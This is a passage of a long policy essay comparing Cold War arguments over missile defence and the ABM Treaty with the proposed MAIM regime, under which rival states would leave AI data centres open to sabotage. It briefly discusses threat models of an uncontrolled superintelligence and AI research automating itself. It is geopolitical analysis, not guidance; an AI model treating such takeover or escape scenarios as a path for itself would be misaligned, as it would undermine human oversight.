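The estimates support McNamara's conclusion less firmly than he suggested. He wrote that a defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", but he also estimated that the larger system would save 25 million lives even after the Soviets had reacted. Offence was not always cheaper than defence either. If Moscow felt safe with the ability to kill 22 million Americans, it could spend one dollar to offset four dollars of American spending. If it wanted to be able to kill 44 million, the costs were equal, and at 66 million it would have to spend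 about $1.67 for every American dollar. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets would want to get back to being able to kill something like 80 million, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966). His case therefore depended more on Soviet determination than on cost, and he thought it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react.

At the Austin meeting General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He argued that countering Nike-X would divert Soviet resources and that Soviet planners would seriously doubt which targets they could hit. He thought the system might save 30 to 50 million lives. When McNamara called the Soviet Union's own defensive effort a waste, General McConnell said it had forced the United States to spend heavily on getting past it. McNamara replied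 that the United States had overreacted.

That admission is good evidence for his theory, although it concerns American behaviour. The Pentagon had sped up its Poseidon submarine missile and planned to fit each Minuteman III missile with three warheads that it could aim at different targets (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs), to be sure of penetrating a Soviet defence. It wanted MIRVs partly as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet defence that did not yet exist. American analysts could not tell whether a second Soviet system, which they called Tallinn, was meant to stop missiles or bombers, so McNamara planned on the assumption that the Soviets would soon defend their major cities. Tallinn turned out to be weak and no major threat, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Rivals who rely on a shared weakness need to be able to see that it still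 exists, because a government that can't tell may build weapons as though it has gone.

### A speech against defences that also announced one

McNamara made his case publicly on 18 September 1967, telling newspaper editors in San Francisco that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that delivering 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). He described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which any build-up by one side, offensive or defensive, triggers a response from the other. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) recounts that McNamara included build-ups that had not happened but realistically might. McNamara argued that a heavy American defence would lead the Soviets to add enough missiles to "cancel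 out our defensive advantage" (quoted in Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*).

In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin defence against China, which had tested a nuclear-armed missile the previous autumn. The newspaper editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) put its cost at $5 billion and quoted McNamara's warning that pressure would grow to expand it into a thick defence aimed at the Soviets. TIME reported that supporters of a thick defence argued that the main threat was Russia, while the retired French general Pierre Gallois called the system useless except as "a sop to the U.S. hawks".

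Politics weighed on the decision. McNamara had told Johnson in Austin how hard it would be to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans protection. But he had already recommended a limited system in December 1966, at about $4 billion. It was compatible with his theory because it would leave the Soviet ability to retaliate almost intact and, by protecting some Minuteman silos, make American retaliation more certain. He also estimated that it would cut American deaths in a 75-missile Chinese attack from 10 million to 1 million.

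McNamara accepted vulnerability to the Soviets because he thought the United States couldn't escape it, but he thought the country could avoid vulnerability to China for a decade or more and recommended that it do so. When rivals are unequal, the stronger one is likely to reason the same way about a proposal for mutual vulnerability.

### Kosygin's reply

When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he pressed him to set a date for talks on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records Kosygin's answer that the tension in the world came much more from offensive weapons, which had grown "beyond reason". Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both kinds. Kosygin was willing to discuss them together, but asked what mankind would gain from a ban on ABMs if both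 countries could keep developing other weapons. He also said he was still shocked that McNamara had defended his policy by pointing out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones.

Kosygin had argued the point more fully that February in London, when he met the British prime minister and foreign secretary. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records the conversation in note form. Kosygin asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He understood that one side's defences would lead the other to develop new missiles. But he said that if all countries could perfect their defences, they would neutralise nuclear war and mankind could live in peace. If they gave up defences instead, he argued, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. He wanted them to renounce nuclear weapons altogether.

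Some of this was bargaining. Kosygin also told the British that ABM systems were so expensive that he did not want to build them. At Glassboro he saw little prospect for disarmament talks while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. By early 1972 Moscow had reportedly proposed banning all defences except those around the two capitals. Still, his forecast about where the money would go could be checked against later events.

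### Brennan's case that choosing vulnerability is perverse

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, accused McNamara's followers of turning a misfortune into a policy. He asked people to imagine that each superpower let the other plant nuclear mines under its major cities. Each could then destroy the other no matter what happened to its own missiles, as assured destruction requires. Brennan thought most citizens would revolt at the idea that this was a sensible way to defend them. Anyone who defends assured destruction but finds the mines absurd has to explain why it is more sensible to deliberately leave the same cities open to missiles.

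His moral objection was that the arrangement was designed to kill millions of innocent people if it ever failed. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, quote his view that a country might accept such a system for a time but should be looking for ways out of it. They add that the system's supporters had not answered him directly because they believed it would prevent any attack, so the question of killing Soviet civilians would never arise.

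Brennan also thought that the number of deaths mattered enormously. By 1968 McNamara was estimating that a war in the mid-1970s might kill 120 million Americans, and that defences costing $10 to $20 billion could cut this to 10 to 40 million if the Soviets did not add to their forces. Brennan argued that in the best case the economy might recover within five to ten years, while a country that had lost over half its people might never recover. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, replied in effect that no real leader would make such calculations, because even ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". The two men could both be right, since Bundy was describing what would deter a leader and Brennan was asking what would happen to the country if deterrence failed.

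Brennan's most practical proposal was to limit missiles strictly and defences loosely. Cutting missiles alone would be cheaper, but he thought the United States would accept deep cuts only with inspections that Moscow was likely to refuse. A small hidden stock can be decisive when each side has very few missiles, but it would matter less against a strong defence. The proposal also answers McNamara's prediction, because it would forbid the Soviet reaction he expected. Jerome Wiesner, a leading opponent of ABM systems, conceded that defences might be "a good buy" if both sides froze their offensive forces, but he didn't believe that Congress, the military and the manufacturers would keep to such an arrangement.

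A further danger is that a defence unable to stop a full attack might still stop a weak and disorganised one, which makes it more useful to the side that strikes first. In his December memorandum, McNamara considered a Soviet force with many accurate MIRVs, which by 1974 could destroy all but 90 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. A nationwide Soviet defence could then intercept much of what remained, although American submarines would still retaliate. Boylan and colleagues reply that if each side defended its missiles as well as its cities, neither would gain much by striking first. That may be true once both defences are in place and working equally well, but if one country finished years before the other, it could exploit its advantage in the meantime, and its rival would have a motive for preventive attack.

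### What the 1972 treaty required

The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2017). A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept the one around Moscow. The Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, after only a few months of operation.

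A hundred interceptors could not protect a large country against a superpower's arsenal, but the treaty also had to stop either side from preparing a bigger system in secret. It banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*. That left fixed launchers, which satellites could count, and large radars that took years to build. A government that abandoned the treaty would therefore have needed years to build a larger defence, and its rival could have used that time to add missiles.

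Each side also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" its rival used to check compliance, and not to hide forbidden work from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Monitoring had exposed the breach long before the radar could work, but the dispute took six years to settle.

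A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

### The build-up that followed

Banning missile defences did not slow the race in missiles, as it should have if defences had been driving it. The United States went on fitting MIRVs to its missiles, although it had justified them partly as an answer to Soviet defences. The Soviets deployed MIRVs as well, and their arsenal of strategic warheads grew dramatically. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes how this growth frightened Americans into believing, wrongly in his view, that they had become vulnerable, and led to a massive American build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

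Kosygin's forecast fits this better than McNamara's. A defender of the treaty can still say that both sides would have built even more warheads if each had also needed to overwhelm a nationwide defence. That is plausible, but it can't be tested. It is harder to argue that mutual vulnerability brought arms-race stability, since both governments plainly thought they had something to gain by building more warheads.

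In *The Revolution that Failed*, which H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses, Brendan Green argues that it was rational to compete because the nuclear stalemate was more fragile than McNamara's followers believed. An advantage might strengthen deterrence, help in a crisis, reassure allies or strain the rival's budget. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, presents the book as evidence of a gap between nuclear theory and what governments did. In an earlier article, Green and Austin Long used Soviet and East European sources to argue that Moscow took the nuclear balance very seriously and doubted that its ability to retaliate would last.

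American critics had suspected this at the time. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, found no equivalent of assured destruction in published Soviet strategy. They also quoted a 1969 Soviet civil defence manual's estimate that evacuating a large city before an attack could cut deaths from as much as 90% of its people to between 5% and 8%. The ABM Treaty did not restrict shelters or evacuation, so a government could honour it and still try to make its cities less vulnerable.

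This evidence needs care because Brennan and his co-authors were campaigning against assured destruction, and a military manual is a poor guide to what a premier privately believes. Kosygin clearly understood McNamara's reasoning, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Leaders can know that they are vulnerable, sign an agreement that depends on that vulnerability and still look for ways to end it. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) used archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders understood the nuclear balance in inconsistent and subjective ways. If so, warhead counts cannot show whether those leaders felt secure.

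American officials had mixed motives for signing too. Cameron (2025) has reopened the question of how much arms control agreements were shaped by strategic stability, the concept that scholars long treated as their intellectual foundation. In 1972 the officials also had practical reasons to want a deal. They doubted that Congress would pay for a large defence, and they thought the United States could not compete with the Soviets in numbers of offensive missiles before 1978. They might therefore have agreed to limit defences without believing that vulnerability was good for their country.

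Some of the build-up had little to do with the other side's latest move. Krepon quotes McNamara advising President Kennedy in 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, later observed that the Soviets built up when the Americans did and kept building when the Americans slowed down. Boylan and colleagues add that the Soviets did not significantly improve their bombers when the United States strengthened its air defences in the 1950s. But the Soviets were developing missiles, which those defences could not stop, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks.

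### After the United States left the treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. His administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, including mobile and space-based systems that the treaty banned. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California.

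Russia replied the next day by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Even with the restrictions on defences lifted, both countries reduced their deployed strategic warheads over the following decade, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550. Their arsenals had grown for more than a decade after the two governments first imposed those restrictions. The end of the Cold War and Russia's finances explain much of the later reduction, so it does not show that defences are harmless. But this history does show that defences alone do not determine the size of arsenals.

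Russia's response came later, in March 2018, when Vladimir Putin unveiled a group of weapons that he presented as an answer to the American withdrawal. They included a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling underwater. Long (2018) notes in *Red Glare* that some commentators called the weapons crazy. They make more sense if Moscow feared what American defences might become. Forty-four interceptors could not stop Russia's retaliation, but a government that takes fifteen years to develop a weapon has to guess what defences it will face when the weapon is ready.

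China had more immediate cause for concern than Russia because it had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States in 2002, few enough for a modest defence to matter. In 2021 analysts using satellite images found that it was building some 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 operational warheads by 2024. McNamara's theory predicts that the country with the smallest force will react most strongly, and China did expand its arsenal by a larger proportion than Russia. But the biggest increase came almost twenty years after the treaty ended. China was also growing richer and more ambitious, and it had reason to fear accurate American conventional weapons as well as interceptors.

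The United States has since returned to the larger goal that McNamara rejected. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country, soon known as Golden Dome, against attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the 1972 treaty banned. Russia and China had already jointly called the project deeply destabilising. Even on Trump's schedule the system would not be complete in late 2026, so it is too early to tell whether a modern defence would work or how far rivals would go to defeat it.

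Meanwhile, the limits on offensive weapons have lapsed. On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did too, but this would not have restored inspections. A large defensive project without a treaty limit on warheads is nearly the opposite of what Brennan recommended. It also makes McNamara's prediction most likely to come true, because a government that wants to overwhelm the defence can legally build more warheads.

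### No war, but many possible reasons

Supporters of mutual vulnerability often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Vulnerability probably helped, because leaders who expected to lose tens of millions of people had a strong reason to be careful. But they also had submarines that could survive an attack, allies who urged restraint, memories of the Second World War and, in several crises, good luck. Historians have only one Cold War to study, so they cannot separate these causes.

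Vulnerability deserves more of the credit than the treaty does. American and Soviet cities were exposed before the 1972 treaty, and American and Russian cities stayed exposed after it ended in 2002, because neither side ever had a defence that could stop a large attack. The record therefore cannot show how a government would behave behind a good defence, which was what McNamara and Brennan most disagreed about.

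The missile defence dispute is more useful for judging whether agreements to stay vulnerable can last. Washington and Moscow kept a limit on missile defences for thirty years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crises of the early 1980s. The limit lasted because the banned equipment was large, slow to build and visible from space, and because few people thought a nationwide defence would work anyway. An agreement to leave AI systems exposed would be harder to sustain if the protection were cheap, effective or easy to hide.

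The treaty also shows what happens when an agreement covers only part of a rivalry. With interceptors restricted, engineers built MIRVs, which made each side's silos more vulnerable and a first strike more tempting. Governments that promised to leave their AI data centres unprotected could likewise compete to find faster and more surprising ways to attack each other's.

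## Leaving AI data centres open to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to make something close to that promise. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on each government being able to disable the other's project before it produces superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The arrangement works only while each side leaves its large data centres open to sabotage by the other.

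The proposal rests on the fear that a state that built and controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, and that a state that lost control of one might get everyone killed. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present MAIM both as a forecast of how great powers will behave and as an arrangement worth preserving. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the two. Even if the forecast is right, the advice could be wrong, because governments might sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

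### Why large projects look easy to disable

Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of chips in a few very large buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently protect such a building from hypersonic missiles. A government could build it underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would also be hard to cool, and very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could still sabotage the site during construction, recruit people who work there, or threaten something else that the owner values.

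Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all this would take money and effort that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

The 2026 drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia support the claim that data centres are exposed to physical attack, but they do not show that an attack can stop a well-funded project to build a more capable model.

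Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power stations, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make the ladder clear to one another in advance.

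They advise building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would also remove a reason for restraint, making an attack easier to order. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, mentions the opposite policy in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government can put likely targets near civilians to convince rivals that it would retaliate, because it would find an attack there harder to ignore.

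### What the ABM Treaty kept exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the missile defence dispute, writing that the superpowers responded to the danger from defences by "safeguarding mutual vulnerabilities, culminating in the 1972 ABM Treaty". They think fortified data centres would be just as alarming, and that even rumours of them could frighten a rival. They conclude, "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady."

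The comparison works well for underground data centres. Like the large radars the treaty restricted, they would be big and slow to build, so a rival would probably have years to respond. Other kinds of protection are much harder to see. A developer can store copies of a model elsewhere, spread training over several sites or improve its computer security, and it has ordinary commercial reasons to do all three.

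Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch their projects and disrupt them without using missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals. An American company would have to shut out criminal gangs while staying open to Chinese intelligence, which is difficult because many security measures block both.

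The treaty left cities open to attack, which preserved each side's ability to retaliate. An understanding about data centres would instead preserve each side's ability to strike first, because it would leave open the projects that a rival fears and would gain from destroying.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
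| When it comes | After the harm | Before the harm |
| What it destroys | The attacker's cities | The feared project |
| What the attacker gains by going first | Little, if the victim can still retaliate | A slower competitor |
| How reliably it works | Almost certainly | Unknown |

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction). In his account, MAD kept the peace because neither side could get away with a first strike. Making first strikes a standing policy would remove that condition.

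### Deterrence or a scheduled attack

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that nuclear deterrence is about retaliation while MAIM is about preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the rules of retaliation. "Preemption" is the right word only if an almost finished superintelligence counts as an attack about to happen. Otherwise, sabotage would be a preventive attack. They lean towards the first view, arguing that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war and that disrupting it is self-defence.

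The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is not an encouraging precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at one of Iran's enrichment plants before 2010. This may have bought time, but it did not prevent open fighting or persuade the Iranian government to stop enriching uranium. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

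MAIM can still count as deterrence if a government can avoid attack by changing what it does. As Schelling argued, a threat deters only if it comes with a promise not to attack those who comply. If Washington knows which projects Beijing will tolerate, it can keep the New Carlisle data centre safe by staying within that limit. If it doesn't know, it can only expect an attack at some point, so it might as well build quickly.

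An older version of the idea dealt with this by putting an agreement first. David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky said that the countries enforcing it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under MAIM, each government could start by enforcing a rule of its own, without first agreeing on one with the others.

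### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of what the other side is doing, certainty about who has attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether an attack would succeed, and whether the owner could lose control of the technology. A developer could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, so a saboteur could never be confident of the result.

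They also think the threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage will be discouraged whoever is behind it. This answers the point about attribution, but it conflicts with their proposal that governments use small attacks to signal growing alarm and warn of worse to come. If an attack is anonymous, the victim may not know which government objected, or to what, and may retaliate against the wrong one.

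Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other in secret, and both still made progress, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences.

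A delay could still matter a great deal. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Delaney later estimated the chance that MAIM would work, counting it as a success if attacks set American AI back by at least six months. With a six-month gap, an attack that just met this threshold would roughly erase the American lead. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the gap between rivals matters more than how good either one's AI is, so stealing a model might work as well as breaking one.

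But an attack large enough to erase the leader's advantage may also put the attacker ahead. If Beijing kept working while New Carlisle was out of action, Washington would see the attack as a bid for dominance, even if Beijing saw it as restoring the balance. Delaney thinks Beijing would attack only if it greatly feared superintelligence, so it would probably agree to limit its own work in exchange for an American slowdown. For such a deal to work, Washington would have to believe this in the days after an attack.

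### Where the line would fall

Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for a forbidden activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

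Abecassis thinks a line drawn there would come too late, and that it would be hard to tell when a developer had crossed it. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

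Events since then have supported Abecassis's view. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of such a feedback loop were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become so important in AI engineering. If full automation is the line, developers have been moving steadily towards it, and no single step has stood out as justifying an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

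Ambiguity about the response works in these cases because both sides can tell when an offence has occurred, such as a jet crossing the border or a blackout. With an AI project, a government may be unsure both how its rival will respond and whether its own work has reached the point that the rival fears.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but must threaten to punish crossings to get those inspections. The government could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to AI, which looks a lot like blackmail. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. This would be easier to enforce, but both countries would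 have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### What the victim has to lose

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who were then all writing for RAND. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or refuses and suffers an attack. If the two losses are equal, the state may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

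Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government, that giving up is worth 0, and that sabotage stops a project 90% of the time. If the government would lose only the project, racing is worth 10 on average, so it races. It would give up only if an attack also caused other losses worth more than about 11. If sabotage worked half the time, those other losses would have to exceed 100.

The two losses are not always equal, though. A government that gives up the race can still use its chips for medicine, business or ordinary military work, but it loses those uses too if a missile destroys the data centre. Governments are most likely to risk the least severe attacks, such as a cyberattack that ruins one training run. These are also the least likely to deter a rival, because the developer can start again and so loses less than it would by giving up.

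Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and each escalation would make the danger clearer to it. If it then hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample evidence that it was belligerent. That last inference is shaky, because a government would have an obvious defensive reason to protect itself after several rounds of sabotage by those same states.

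Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend beyond AI to be frightening enough. A government would then be threatening to punish a rival as well as to stop its project, which would increase the risk of a wider war. Mueller reaches a similar view from the defender's side. If the United States answered an attack on its data centres by hitting Chinese ones, that might not discourage Beijing, because a state that is losing may be happy to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen".

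In MAIM's favour, Abecassis points out that governments, like people, often avoid a gamble even when the average result looks good. Leaders facing a 90% chance of losing an enormous investment, and some chance of a war, might stop even if continuing would be better on average. He adds that fear of a rival's superintelligence could instead make them reckless.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

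Each side would also have to monitor what the other was doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that either could monitor the other well enough. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but better algorithms can matter just as much and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals. Work on superintelligence may also proceed at many sites at once, and a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can report it. Spies who check on a rival's progress may also steal its methods and speed up the race.

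Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a government might make, missing a real bid for dominance and attacking a harmless project. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to surge ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Harmless projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a good monitoring system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Monitoring catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 projects the results would be:

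| | Real bids for dominance | Other projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are true. If monitoring caught 99% of the real bids, that share would rise only to 29%. It would rise to about 65% if monitoring instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless projects rather than 5%.

A second check would help too. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 87% of the projects that both checks flagged would be real bids, although requiring both would miss four of the 20. But the mistakes might well be related, since a large order of chips for a cloud service could mislead both the analysts who study satellite pictures and those who study trade records.

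A government might attack even if it knew that most alarms were false. With 49 false alarms for every 18 true ones, attacking on every alarm makes sense to a leader who thinks missing a real bid is more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A leader who believes a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence will set that ratio far higher. The higher Hendrycks and colleagues put the stakes, the less evidence a government that agrees with them should need before attacking.

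Arnold describes how this could lead each side to conclude that it had better attack first, because the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is near. This is Schelling's problem of imperfect alarms again. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, governments would have the same fears but no agreed escalation ladder, inspections or talks to contain them. This is a fair defence of the ladder and the inspections, but not of the understanding that governments won't harden their data centres. If a government attacks by mistake, a well-protected data centre may survive and leave time for an apology, but an exposed one probably won't.

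### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The case for sabotage assumes that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. Today a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still destroy its rival's cities. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that a state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others if AI undermined nuclear deterrence. They said the open question is whether it will.

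James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same RAND collection as Mueller, thinks AI will almost certainly not enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a very clever AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose the location of its forces at random. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines into a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

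He is equally doubtful about a perfect missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He cites North Korea as an example of what even a small arsenal can do. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority hasn't made it safe to invade or led it to give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that AI could make one country much richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

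If he is right, the loser of an AI race has much less to fear and much less reason to attack, and the leader has less reason to race. Sabotage would also be riskier, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. In the earlier worked example, losing the race peacefully would be worth more and a successful strike would be worth less.

Rendall and colleagues object that leaders may act on unfounded fears. They add that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Mueller agrees that beliefs matter more than the facts. Fearon concedes that better tools for finding missiles could start a costly arms race, and that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a crisis. His argument gives a well-informed government a reason to wait, but governments may not be well informed.

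Nuclear weapons also do little to discourage small attacks. Mueller expects subtle or limited sabotage below some threshold to carry almost no risk of nuclear retaliation, although nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. Under MAIM, states can therefore credibly threaten covert interference, which mostly delays a project, but their threats of physical attacks that might stop it altogether are much less credible.

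### Who would attack, and who would rather wait

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes such attacks more or less likely. They think war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state that already has artificial general intelligence is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a laggard is to attack to prevent one.

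This counts against an understanding that rivals won't harden their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the laggard holding back the leader, but the same understanding would also expose the laggard's data centres to a leader with better hackers and weapons, when that leader had most to gain from stopping others catching up.

For the case in which China is behind, Delaney gives a 70% chance that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. All three things have to go right, and multiplying the figures, which are personal judgments, gives about a 25% chance that they do. The same estimates imply a 40% chance that Washington would not back down once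 Beijing had attacked.

Western accounts of Chinese thinking suggest that the first step is uncertain. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as building the most capable model. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is racing to superintelligence. These are outsiders' readings, and Chinese officials may think differently in private.

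Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies develop advanced AI first and then copy them. It might expect to put the technology to better use, or doubt that Washington could control what a private company had built. A government with this plan would spy on American data centres, such as the one in New Carlisle, but would not sabotage them, because it would want to keep learning from them.

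MAIM would then restrain nobody. The United States would have no Chinese threat to fear and could race ahead, perhaps until China hastily changed its mind. Russia may be more dangerous, because it has many nuclear weapons and a weak AI industry. Delaney thinks it has more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a country might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

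### Promising not to attack

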